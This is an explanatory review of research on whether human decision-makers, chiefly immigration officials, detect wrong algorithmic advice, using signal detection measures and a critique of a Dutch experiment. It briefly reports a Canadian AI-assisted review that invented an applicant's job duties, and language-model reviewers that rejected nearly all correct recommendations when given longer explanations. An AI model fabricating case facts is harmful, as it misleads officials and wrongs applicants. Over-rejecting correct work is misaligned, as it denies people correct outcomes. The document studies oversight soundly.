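# Do Explanations and Training Help Decision-Makers Catch Wrong Algorithmic Advice?

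## Wrong advice and the person who must decide

Algorithmic decision support is software that proposes a decision and leaves the final choice to a person. Governments use it for permits, tax, social benefits and the admission of immigrants, and hospitals use it to read mammograms and to point out growths during a colonoscopy. The software's advice is wrong when it differs from the correct decision. Agencies keep a person in charge partly so that someone will notice wrong advice and reject it. When computers took over much of the work in aircraft cockpits, psychologists began to study whether people do notice it. Researchers in public administration took up the question much later.

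Suppose an official must grant or refuse a residence permit to a foreign worker. The file holds an application form, an employment contract, a passport scan and a diploma. Before the official opens any of them, the screen shows the word "refuse". In this example, which uses a simplified law and invented figures, the law requires a salary of at least €3,000 a month, and the screen gives the applicant's salary as €2,450.

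### How the advice can be wrong

The salary may be a typing error. If the contract gives €3,450 and a clerk typed €2,450, the software applied a correct rule to a false number. An official can catch this by comparing the two figures, which takes no special knowledge, only enough doubt about the figure on the screen to open the contract. The law firm Withers notes in *AI, Immigration And The Data-Driven Border State* (2026) that automated immigration systems often treat the underlying data as correct. False facts can also enter through a summary, and an official who reads only the summary has nothing to compare it with. The British Home Office uses a generative AI tool to summarise asylum cases. The campaign group Open Rights Group reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that the department's experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026.

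Or the salary really is €2,450, but the law sets a lower threshold for people who have just finished a degree in the country, and nobody wrote that exception into the software. The figures on the screen are all correct, so the official has to know that the exception exists and see from the date on the diploma that it covers the applicant. Such gaps are hard to avoid. Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020) point out in *Will Algorithms Blind People?* that legislators write in abstract terms, and somebody has to interpret the text before it can become a rule a computer can apply.

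Wrong advice may also come from the past decisions that software learns from. Suppose officials spent years refusing applicants of one nationality more readily than the law allowed. Software trained on those decisions will reproduce the bias, and may advise refusing a person who meets every condition. An attentive official could notice that the advice does not fit that person's file, but would have to compare many files to see the pattern, and caseworkers usually see one at a time.

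Some such tools have used nationality. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, recount that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal the tax authorities relied on an algorithm that used nationality as a predictor. The British Home Office sorted visa applications into red, amber and green by nationality and other factors, according to the immigration information service EIN, until the threat of a court case led it to drop the tool in 2020. Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* quotes a campaigner who said the tool had turned decades of discriminatory practice into software. A search for independent evidence can also lead back to the tool's own results. The charity Public Law Project argues in *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm* that only the tool's results suggest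 that the nationalities it flags most are more likely to enter sham marriages.

### What the official can see of the reasons

Two kinds of software produce most of the advice in question. Business rules are if-then statements, written by people, that derive a decision from the facts of a case. The Dutch immigration service, for example, has run an automated system of this kind since 2010. A machine-learning model learns from past cases how to predict a decision or outcome, without anyone writing the rules down. Both give wrong advice when the input is wrong, such as a mistyped salary. According to Janssen and colleagues, their other typical weaknesses differ: rules may be based on a misreading of the law or fail to cover an unusual case, while a model inherits any bias in its historical data and also handles exceptions badly.

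An explanation is information, shown with the advice, about why the algorithm gave it. When the algorithm follows business rules, the explanation can be the reasoning itself. The official opens a rule trace, which lists the rules the software applied and the facts it applied them to: "Required salary €3,000. Recorded salary €2,450. Condition not met. Refuse." An official who has the contract at hand can find the typing error in seconds. The missing exception for graduates is much harder to find this way, because a trace can list only rules that somebody wrote.

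A learned model has no such rule to display. Developers can show a list of weighted features instead, that is, the facts that moved the result and a number for how far each one moved it. In a simple model the numbers add up to a score *s*, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) turns the score into a probability. For the permit, with invented numbers again and plus signs pointing towards refusal, the list might look like this:

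| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.5 |
| Recorded salary of €2,450 | +1.4 |
| Employer with fewer than ten staff | +0.6 |
| Nationality | +0.9 |
| Contract of 24 months | −0.5 |
| Total | +1.9 |

A total of 1.9 gives a refusal probability of 0.87, and the screen shows "refuse, 87%". This percentage is a confidence score, the algorithm's stated probability that its advice is right. If the clerk had typed €3,450, the salary line might have been −0.6 and the total −0.1. The probability of refusal would then have been 0.48, and the advice would have been "grant". The official cannot tell this from the 87%, because it was calculated on the assumption that the typed salary was correct.

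The list is more useful than the bare percentage. It shows the salary, and the +0.9 beside nationality should make an official question the advice. But a model with no nationality field can still use nationality indirectly, for example through the consulate that received the application, and a consulate looks harmless on the list. For more complicated models, a separate program usually has to estimate the weights, so the list only approximates what the model computed.

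Other systems retrieve a similar past case, such as "Salary €2,400, contract of 24 months, same occupation: refused." Officials are used to precedent, so they may find this the most natural kind of explanation. But it is useful only if the earlier decision was right and the two cases are also alike in the fact that matters, which for this applicant may be the recent degree.

The common form of explanation for images is a heatmap, a coloured layer over the picture that marks the areas with the most influence on the result. If the agency runs the passport scan through a forgery detector, the official might see red along the edge of the photograph. The red shows where to look, but the official must still work out whether the edge shows tampering or only a crease.

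An explanation can also be a written rationale, which a language model can now produce for any case: "The applicant's salary falls below the threshold, and the documents do not establish an exemption." It reads like a note from a colleague, but nothing guarantees that it matches either the computation behind the advice or the file. In a 2026 Canadian case, the immigration department refused a woman permanent residence after an AI-assisted review made up details of her job duties, according to a Toronto Star report described in Jagannathan's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. Minfin's *Канада отказала научной сотруднице в виде на жительство* (2026), a Russian-language account of the same story, adds that she was a researcher at McMaster University with a degree in immunology, and that the refusal letter listed duties in robotics and electronics. Minfin guesses that the officer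 simply signed the text. The department maintains that officers may not use generative AI when they decide an application. Still, the letter went out, and anyone who had compared it with the application should have seen the mismatch.

### Automation bias and its opposite

This may have been a case of what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to let automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, gave the classic description of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when the permit official refuses an application because of a mistyped salary. In an omission error, a person misses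 a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when an official grants a permit on a forged diploma that triggered no warning.

An experiment from the same research programme, which Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*, shows how strong the effect can be. Eighty students flew simulated flights, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave six instructions that the other instruments contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

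The students with the aid put its accuracy at about 82%, when it was really 94%. They still followed it against instruments they knew to be perfect, so blind faith in the aid is not a good explanation. These were undergraduates in a laboratory with several things to do at once, so the numbers do not apply to an immigration office. But people there could also know that an aid is fallible and still not check it.

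The same experiment also shows why telling people to distrust the machine cannot solve the problem. Across all 100 events, the students with the aid responded correctly 88.67 times on average, against 83.68 for those without. People who ignore right advice lose this benefit, a failure researchers call underreliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial that may show the same failure in medicine. Doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 92%, so however the doctors used its answers, they missed most of the possible gain. An official who overrules every recommendation would catch every wrong one but also reject every right one. A fair test therefore has to separate sensitivity, how well a person tells wrong advice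 from right, from response tendency, how ready the person is to reject advice of any kind.

The cockpit research seems to apply at least partly to today's systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. It adds that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary by task, interface and accountability.

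*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that people become complacent when manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. A caseworker with a long queue is in a similar position.

An interface can make it harder to reject wrong advice. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. In August 2025 the campaign group Privacy International complained, in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, about a Home Office tool that uses business rules to recommend immigration enforcement decisions. According to the complaint, caseworkers must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting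 one, and they have longer to revise a rejection than an acceptance. If that description is right, accepting a recommendation always takes less effort than rejecting it. Greater personal accountability for decisions could counteract this, and Bengio and colleagues list it among the remedies that researchers have proposed outside AI.

Automation bias does not appear in every study. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, in which a prediction contradicted other evidence about the case. Some participants were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This is good evidence against a special deference to machines in that setting, but it does not show how often people follow wrong advice from either source, which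 is what matters to the applicant whose case is being decided.

### What agencies expect of the person

Governments speak as though human review works. In Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog*, the press secretary of Canada's immigration minister said that "all refusal decisions are made by trained officers following a full human review". Lawyers in the same article doubt that the review is full. Canada refused one lawyer's client a visitor visa on the grounds that her family ties there made her likely to overstay. Her partner was Canadian, but her children, relatives and friends were all in the Philippines. The department denies that technology is behind the rise in court challenges, and a single lawyer's example cannot show that it is.

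Janssen and colleagues tested the official confidence in an experiment with Dutch immigration cases. They predicted that people would decide more cases correctly with transparent algorithms than with opaque ones, and that experienced people would do better than inexperienced ones. Training is an older remedy than transparency. In Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka suggested pointing out potential errors during training as the most immediate step, while conceding that there were no quick answers. Today's version is AI-literacy training, which teaches people what AI systems can do, how they fail and how to check their output.

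In the residence permit case, explanations, experience and training each help only if the official still opens the contract after seeing "refuse" on the screen. A person with all three is expected to stop the errors, and this sounds quite reasonable here. The rule trace shows the mistyped salary, an experienced official remembers the exception for graduates, and a trained one has heard that models repeat the habits in old files.

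## How to measure whether people catch wrong advice

An official who sees "refuse" on the screen can follow the advice or reject it, and the advice is either right or wrong. A study of detection has to count all four combinations. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, did this with used cars. They asked 240 people whether the asking price in a listing was reasonable or too high, and showed them the opinion of a language model, GPT-5.1, beside each listing. Three car experts had judged the prices independently, and the researchers picked listings so that the model was right in exactly 75% of cases. Sixty participants saw only the model's verdict. Their decisions divided as follows, in per cent of all cases:

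| | Followed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 50.8 (correct decision) | 24.2 (false override) |
| Advice wrong | 14.1 (overreliance) | 10.9 (detection) |

When there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice makes the correct decision. With three or more, a person can reject wrong advice and still get the case wrong. The bottom row shows detection, and these participants rejected about 44% of the wrong advice. That figure means little without the top row, which shows that they also rejected about 32% of the right advice. Someone who rejected a third of the recommendations at random would have caught about a third of the errors.

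### What accuracy, agreement and trust leave out

The most obvious measure is the share of final decisions that are correct, which was 61.8% for this group. Another 60 participants saw a fuller display, with separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical data and a written reason for each verdict. They decided 66.9% of cases correctly but rejected only 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8% for the other group. They followed the model more often, which raised their accuracy because 75% of its recommendations were right. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had always followed it. The gain in accuracy was larger than chance would easily produce, but Mishra and colleagues could not distinguish the differences in detection between their displays from chance. The safest reading is that detection did not improve, which the accuracy figure alone cannot show.

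Accuracy is still the usual measure. In *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians who worked with AI. Of the 33 that measured performance, 26 used accuracy. Thirteen of the 45 split their results by whether the advice was right, but only two measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice.

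Agreement rates are even less informative. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, an official who rejects exactly those 100 agrees with the software 90% of the time and decides every case correctly. A colleague who accepts the 100 wrong recommendations and rejects 100 correct ones also agrees 90% of the time, but decides 200 cases wrongly. If an agency publishes only how often its caseworkers overrule a tool, readers can't tell these two patterns apart. Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and make the same objection to counting how often people change their minds after seeing advice, since the change may be for the better or for the worse.

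Researchers also ask people how much they trust the system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied on the AI more followed its recommendations more often (correlation 0.425). The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation between people. But those who follow recommendations more often may be following wrong ones too, so the ratings don't show whether people catch errors. People who give low ratings may also still rely on the system. Skitka's students underrated their automated aid and followed it anyway.

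### Sensitivity and response tendency

Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard method for studying judgements made on uncertain evidence, such as whether a test result indicates disease. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who supervise AI, with the system's mistakes as the signal. These mistakes include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, so somebody must decide which recommendations were unfair before anyone can measure whether people caught them, which is difficult. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring in the same terms and separates two conditions for success. The cues to an error must be accessible, and the person must notice them. For example, if the employment contract is missing from a permit file, the person checking it cannot detect a mistyped salary, however closely they look.

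The theory works like this. Every recommendation leaves the reviewer with some degree of doubt. Wrong advice causes more doubt on average, but the two kinds overlap, since a correct refusal can look odd and a mistaken one quite ordinary. The reviewer rejects whatever exceeds a personal threshold of doubt. Let *H* be the share of wrong advice that the reviewer rejects and *F* the share of right advice that the reviewer rejects. If doubt follows a bell curve of the same width in both cases, then

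sensitivity: *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

response tendency: *c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves. A reviewer with zero sensitivity cannot tell wrong advice from right. Response tendency, *c*, is the position of the threshold, which is positive for reviewers who are reluctant to reject advice and negative for those who are quick to reject it.

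Three invented reviewers each decide the same 1,000 cases, with 100 wrong recommendations among them:

| Reviewer | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 870 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.52 | −0.08 | 755 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.02 | 2.90 | 0.61 | 962 |

Reviewer A catches 60 of the 100 errors but also rejects 90 of the 900 right recommendations. That leaves 60 + 810 = 870 correct decisions, 30 fewer than the agency would get by always following the software.

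Suppose the agency now gives A a stern talk about the dangers of AI, and A starts deciding like Reviewer B. Detection rises from 60% to 80%, and the talk would look like a success if this were the only number reported. But B also rejects 225 right recommendations and ends with 755 correct decisions. Sensitivity has hardly changed, and the reviewer just has a lower threshold for rejecting advice. Reviewer C catches the same 80 errors as B but rejects only 18 right recommendations, so C is better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

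Whether B is worse than A depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. B lets 20 fewer errors through but adds 135 false overrides, so B is better if a missed error does more harm than about seven false overrides. That could well be true in cancer screening, where a false override may mean one more test. It is harder to defend for residence permits, where a false override can mean refusing someone who qualifies.

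For the used-car results, the same calculation, pooled over participants, gives a sensitivity of about 0.31 with the bare verdict and 0.38 with the fullest display, both very low. *c* rose from about 0.31 to 0.56, so participants mainly became more reluctant to reject the advice.

Accuracy can also stay level while the threshold moves. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a certain theme was present among 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had AI help that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Their *c* was 0.19 lower than that of people without AI, and 0.34 lower when an explanation came with the recommendation. These scores are not directly comparable with those from the formulas above,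 because a "hit" in this experiment means spotting a theme, whereas in the formulas it means rejecting wrong advice.

An experiment with language models as reviewers shows why *F* matters. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. The models rejected over 99% of the faulty ones. But when the recommendations came with a longer account of how they were produced, the most susceptible model rejected 96% of the correct ones, up from 58%. A test with only faulty recommendations would have given that model a nearly perfect score. People may not react to such accounts in the same way, but a test of people that used only faulty recommendations could also fail to show that they reject correct ones.

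### Recording a first judgement

If Reviewer A follows a wrong recommendation to refuse, the recommendation may have changed A's mind, or A may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. *H* counts both cases as misses. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) separate them in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* by asking for a judgement before the advice appears. Their participants read a hotel review, said whether it was fake or genuine, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own.

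If Reviewer A had worked this way and had judged 70% of the cases correctly alone, the 1,000 cases might have divided like this:

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | 56 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 14 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 26 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 186 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 84 |
| Right | Right | Right | 624 |
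| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |

The 14 cases in which advice turned a right first judgement into a wrong decision are negative consultations. There were also 186 beneficial corrections, so A gains a lot from the software overall, though A would have done even better by always following it. The table also shows that A missed 26 of the 40 undetected errors by making the same mistake as the software. Warning A not to give in to the software might prevent some of the 14 errors, but it would do little about the 26, because in those cases A lacks some knowledge of the law or the file.

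Schemmer and colleagues summarise such data in two ratios. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first judgements that the person kept when the advice was wrong. Reviewer A kept 56 out of 70, or 0.80. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first judgements that the person corrected when the advice was right. Reviewer A corrected 186 out of 270, or 0.69. Someone who always followed right advice and rejected wrong advice would score 1 on both.

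In the hotel experiment, participants who saw the AI's verdicts without explanations kept a correct first answer 72% of the time when the AI contradicted it. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched only 30% of the time. Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it. The advice changed quite a few answers, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, but someone looking only at accuracy would conclude that it made almost no difference.

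Like *H* and *F*, the two ratios have to be read together, because a person who becomes more willing to follow advice, right or wrong, will score higher on relative AI reliance and lower on relative self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples shifted both ratios in these directions, raising relative AI reliance compared with lists of features and lowering relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

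The ratios leave out every case in which the first judgement and the advice agree. Schemmer and colleagues argue that nobody can observe reliance in those cases, since a person who keeps their answer may or may not be relying on the software. Leaving them out is reasonable for studying how advice influences people, but it drops the 26 shared mistakes. Those mistakes still matter because an applicant whom the official and the software both wrongly refuse is still wrongly refused. A study of detection therefore needs *H*, which includes those cases, alongside the ratios.

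A more awkward problem with asking for first judgements is that it makes people look at the evidence before any advice appears, when automation bias consists partly in not looking. The permit official sees "refuse" before opening the file, so a study that reverses the order may find fewer misses than an office would. Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of their 22 experiments used this design, so the problem could affect much of the literature. The order does seem to matter. Jackson and colleagues cite one clinical study in which performance was higher when the AI's recommendation came first. Researchers can avoid the problem by giving a separate group no advice, as Skitka did with her students. Comparing the groups then shows how many errors the advice causes on average, but not in which cases.

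### How often the advice is wrong

With a much worse system, one that gives 500 wrong recommendations in 1,000, Reviewer A catches 300 errors and keeps 450 of the right recommendations, for 750 correct decisions. Reviewer B catches 400 and keeps 375, for 775. B now scores higher than A, although neither reviewer has changed. The two score equally when about 43% of the advice is wrong. C remains ahead of both, with 890. Samara, in *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments*, warns of this problem in psychology generally, because raw accuracy mixes sensitivity with response tendency and shifts when one kind of case is more common than the other.

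The best threshold moves as well. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the standard result, in which it depends on how common the signal is, on sensitivity and on what each kind of mistake costs. If both kinds cost the same and a share *p* of the advice is wrong, the best value of *c* is ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] divided by *d′*. For someone with Reviewer A's sensitivity, this works out as follows:

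| Share of advice that is wrong | Best *c* | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 78% |
| 10% | 1.43 | 25% |
| 1% | 2.99 | about 1% |

At a 10% error rate, this reviewer would make about 913 correct decisions, slightly more than by blindly following the system, but would miss three in four errors. At 1%, the reviewer should almost never object. So a person who misses nearly all of a good system's errors may be maximising correct decisions rather than being lazy. Unless it can raise sensitivity, an agency that wants those errors caught has to treat a miss as much worse than a false override and accept more false overrides.

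Experiments mostly use systems that err far more often than this. The AI in the hotel experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues selected the reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong. Otherwise each participant would have seen only about two wrong verdicts in 16 reviews, too few to measure anything about that person. But the selection changes which strategies score well. Always following the AI scores 50% on the selected reviews and would score about 86% on an ordinary sample, so rejecting the AI's advice too readily lowers accuracy only a little in the experiment but would lower it much more outside it. Accuracy figures from the Dutch immigration experiment also depend on how often its algorithms erred.

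The formula for *d′* does not contain the error rate. Still, using a measured *d′* to predict how people would perform with a more reliable system assumes that they examine the thousandth recommendation as closely as the tenth, even if the software has been right nearly every time. Studies of long monitoring tasks give some reason to doubt this, because detection rates in them tend to fall over time. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that either lower sensitivity or a higher threshold could produce the fall, and that the usual tasks yield too few false alarms to tell which. The difference matters to an agency because new instructions might correct a threshold but would not help an official who has stopped reading the files properly.

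In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), online participants judged whether statements were true or false while seeing the AI's stated probability. When the AI was confident, and so probably right, people put in less effort, though this only slightly reduced the quality of their own information. They were also less accurate than the AI alone on those cases, mostly because they overrated their own judgement and so overrode the AI too often.

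Agarwal and colleagues conclude that software should decide the cases where its confidence is high and leave the uncertain ones to people. If a person must decide every case, they recommend showing that person the AI's full assessment, which led to significantly better decisions than giving no assistance. They ran the experiment with GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, they estimate that the best division of labour would be negligibly more accurate on this task than leaving everything to the software.

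## The Dutch immigration experiment with business rules and machine learning

Janssen and colleagues asked people to grant or refuse 30 asylum requests and residence permit applications. People decided without advice, with recommendations from business rules, or with those from a machine-learning model. Although half of the recommendations were wrong, people decided more cases correctly with advice than without it, and did best with the business rules. Janssen and colleagues concluded that explainable algorithms, combined with experience, help people detect wrong advice, but their figures support only part of that conclusion.

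### Cases, errors and screens

The researchers modelled their cases on the work of the Dutch immigration service, which publishes a lot about how it decides. They used the service's rules and listed the facts that can affect a decision, such as country of origin, age, profession, income, reason for coming and, in some cases, religion or political convictions. They left out every case whose outcome was open to dispute. A decision counted as correct if it followed the legislation.

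The researchers wrote exceptions and ambiguous phrases into the case descriptions to make the algorithms fail. The business rules did not cover all the exceptions and could not interpret the ambiguous phrases. The machine learning model had learned from data with mistakes in it and missed subtle differences between cases. The researchers also entered some wrong input data, with errors ranging from obvious to complex, and used a few rules that did not suit the context.

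All participants first received instructions and the relevant law. Those deciding without advice saw the case and an explanation of how to decide. The business-rules screen added a recommendation, and participants could open the rules behind it and the input data. The machine-learning screen showed a recommendation with a certainty figure, and participants could go back to the case and check it by hand. Janssen and colleagues treat the business rules as the transparent algorithm and the machine-learning model as the opaque one.

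Participants had to grant or refuse every application and could not ask for more information. They got no feedback, and nobody told them how often the algorithms were right.

The researchers could not recruit enough officials at the immigration service, so most participants were students, nearly all aged 22 to 30, on master's programmes that prepare people for government work. A few civil servants from a large administrative organisation also took part. About a quarter of the students said they had worked in public administration. The researchers counted participants as "experienced" if they had applied for a Dutch residence permit themselves, whether or not they had done such work, and so placed the international students in that group.

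### The scores and the four hypotheses

The average numbers of correct decisions, out of 30, were:

| | No advice | Machine learning | Business rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| Experienced | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| Both groups | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

Janssen and colleagues hypothesised that algorithms would lead to more correct decisions, that the type of algorithm would affect the outcome, and that transparency and experience would each help. They consider all four hypotheses confirmed.

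The only evidence for the hypotheses about algorithm type and transparency is that participants made 1.15 more correct decisions with rules than with the machine learning model. Transparency is only one possible reason for this difference. The rules screen showed rules and input data but no certainty figure, and the model's screen showed a certainty figure but no rules. Both algorithms gave the same number of wrong recommendations, but errors from a rule that overlooks an exception may also be easier to catch than errors from a model that has learned from bad data. To isolate the effect of the explanation, the researchers would have had to show the same recommendations with and without the rules, as Schemmer and colleagues later did with explanations for hotel reviews.

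Scores also varied less with advice. Among inexperienced participants, the standard deviation fell from about 3.9 correct decisions without advice to 2.5 with rules. Janssen and colleagues take this as a sign that algorithms make decisions more consistent. But the standard deviation only measures how much total scores vary, and two participants who each score 24 may have made their six errors on different applicants.

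### How much wrong advice people caught

The paper does not report results separately for right and wrong recommendations, but if 15 of the 30 recommendations in each condition were wrong, the averages give a minimum rate at which participants rejected wrong advice. Inexperienced participants with machine learning decided an average of 23.13 cases correctly. At most 15 of these came with right advice, so participants must have rejected wrong advice in at least 8.13 cases, or 54% of the 15. The same arithmetic gives minimums of 62% for inexperienced participants with rules, 74% for experienced ones with machine learning and 82% for experienced ones with rules.

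These minimums assume that nobody ever rejected right advice. If inexperienced participants with machine learning rejected 20% of the right recommendations, they must have caught 74% of the wrong ones to reach the same score. When exactly half the advice is wrong, the total score fixes the difference between the detection rate *H* and the false override rate *F*, but neither rate on its own. Calculated from the published averages, the difference in percentage points is:

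| | Ignoring all advice | Machine learning | Business rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 41 | 54 | 62 |
| Experienced | 68 | 74 | 82 |

The first column is included because people can reject wrong advice without noticing that it is wrong. An inexperienced participant who never looked at the recommendations would decide 71% of cases correctly, and so would go against about 71% of the wrong recommendations and 29% of the right ones. The minimum of 54% is below 71%, so it isn't evidence that participants with machine learning caught more errors than they would have by ignoring the software. The wider gap does show that their decisions separated right advice from wrong advice better.

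Janssen and colleagues state that people identified more mistakes with rules than with machine learning, which they infer from the higher total. The total could also have risen because people rejected fewer correct recommendations. For inexperienced participants, 1.2 fewer such rejections would explain the whole difference between the algorithms, even if they caught no more errors.

### Why advice that is right half the time could help

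Inexperienced participants gained about two correct decisions with the model and three with the rules, even though the advice was right only half the time. With two possible answers, and if the software recommends granting and refusing equally often, such a recommendation alone is no more informative than a coin toss, because the correct decision is "refuse" just as often after a recommendation to grant as after one to refuse. An uneven split could carry some information, but the paper does not give the split.

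A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of ways to combine human and AI judgements, shows how selective people must have been. Let *p* be the share of cases a person would decide correctly alone. Let *r* be how often the person takes right advice when they would otherwise have been wrong, and *w* how often they take wrong advice when they would otherwise have been right. If half the advice is right, the formula reduces to

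change in accuracy = ½[(1 − *p*)*r* − *pw*]

For inexperienced participants, *p* is 0.71. They have far more right judgements to lose than wrong ones to correct, so they break even only if they are about 2.4 times as likely to accept right advice as wrong advice. Someone who followed the software in 30% of disagreements, whether it was right or not, would drop from 21.2 correct decisions to about 19.3.

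The actual gains limit the possible values of *r* and *w*. The next table gives the lowest possible *r*, which applies if people never gave up a right judgement, and the highest possible *w*, which applies if they corrected every mistake that right advice could correct.

| | Own mistakes corrected, at least | Right judgements given up, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced, machine learning | 44% | 23% |
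| Inexperienced, business rules | 71% | 12% |
| Experienced, machine learning | 40% | 11% |
| Experienced, business rules | 86% | 3% |

The Dutch participants, especially the experienced ones with rules, must have been much more selective than the people who saw bare verdicts on hotel reviews (30% and 28%). The calculation assumes that people would have done equally well alone on cases with right and wrong advice. If the cases that were hard for the software were also hard for them, they would have made fewer mistakes on the cases with right advice, and must have corrected an even larger share of those mistakes. Students are unlikely to have managed this by judging bare recommendations. Something else on the screen probably helped them decide the cases.

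The rules themselves are the obvious candidate. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an explanation computed from the facts of a case and the algorithm's prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. It can still help real people, who don't extract everything the facts contain. A student with a page of legislation and a case description can use a list of the conditions that apply as a checklist. The line "Required salary €3,000" shows them what to look up, even if they ignore the recommendation below it. If students used the rules this way, the rules helped them apply the law, and any improvement in checking the algorithm was a by-product. A fourth experimental condition, showing the rules without a recommendation, could have tested this.

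Seeing the input data could have helped in a similar way. When the software had used a wrong figure, a participant could compare it with the case and find the fact that mattered. A recommendation that contradicts a person's first impression may also make them reread the case, which could help even if the recommendation was no better than chance.

The machine-learning screen showed the certainty figure but no rules. Suppose 13 of the 15 high-certainty recommendations were right, but only 2 of the 15 low-certainty ones were. The model would be right in half of the 30 cases. An inexperienced participant who followed the high-certainty recommendations and decided the other 15 cases alone would get about 13 + 10.6 = 23.6 cases right, close to the actual average of 23.13.

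Li and Steyvers (2025) studied this effect in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making*. They use "metacognitive sensitivity" to mean how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They asked 110 people online to pick the most common colour among moving dots, with help from an AI that gave an answer and a confidence score. People did better when the AI's confidence was more informative. In their mathematical model, a less accurate AI can help more than a more accurate one if its confidence is more informative. Janssen and colleagues don't report whether their model was less certain when it was wrong, so this explanation of the gain is a guess.

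### Experience and transparency

According to the paper's conclusion, understanding of decisions combined with experience is the most important factor in deciding correctly with AI support. Experience and business rules were each associated with higher scores, and the group with both scored highest, but there is no sign that one strengthened the other. If experience helped people make better use of a transparent algorithm, the gap between experienced and inexperienced participants should be widest with business rules. It was widest without advice, at 4.0 correct decisions, compared with about 3 with either algorithm. The paper's test for such an interaction was not significant (p = 0.868).

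Experienced participants had less room to improve, so the comparison may slightly understate how much the rules helped them. Rules removed 36% of the mistakes made by inexperienced participants and 43% of those made by experienced ones. This slightly supports the authors' idea, but the difference is small and the paper did not test it.

A bigger problem is that the "experienced" participants, the international students, knew the process as applicants. Applicants for a residence permit have to find out which conditions apply and which documents prove them, and this could well help in deciding such cases. But an official learns from deciding many cases and from seeing where the software tends to fail. The researchers also could not assign experience at random, so the international students may have differed from the other students in motivation or earlier education. The screens reproduced in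 the paper were originally in Dutch, which makes the international students' lead a little surprising.

Real caseworkers may also have less experience than one would expect. IND, the Dutch immigration service, says that asylum decisions have become more complicated while its staff's average experience has fallen, mainly because it hired many people in a short time. This makes it more important to know what experience contributes. The experiment provides little evidence on this, and later studies of working professionals are more informative.

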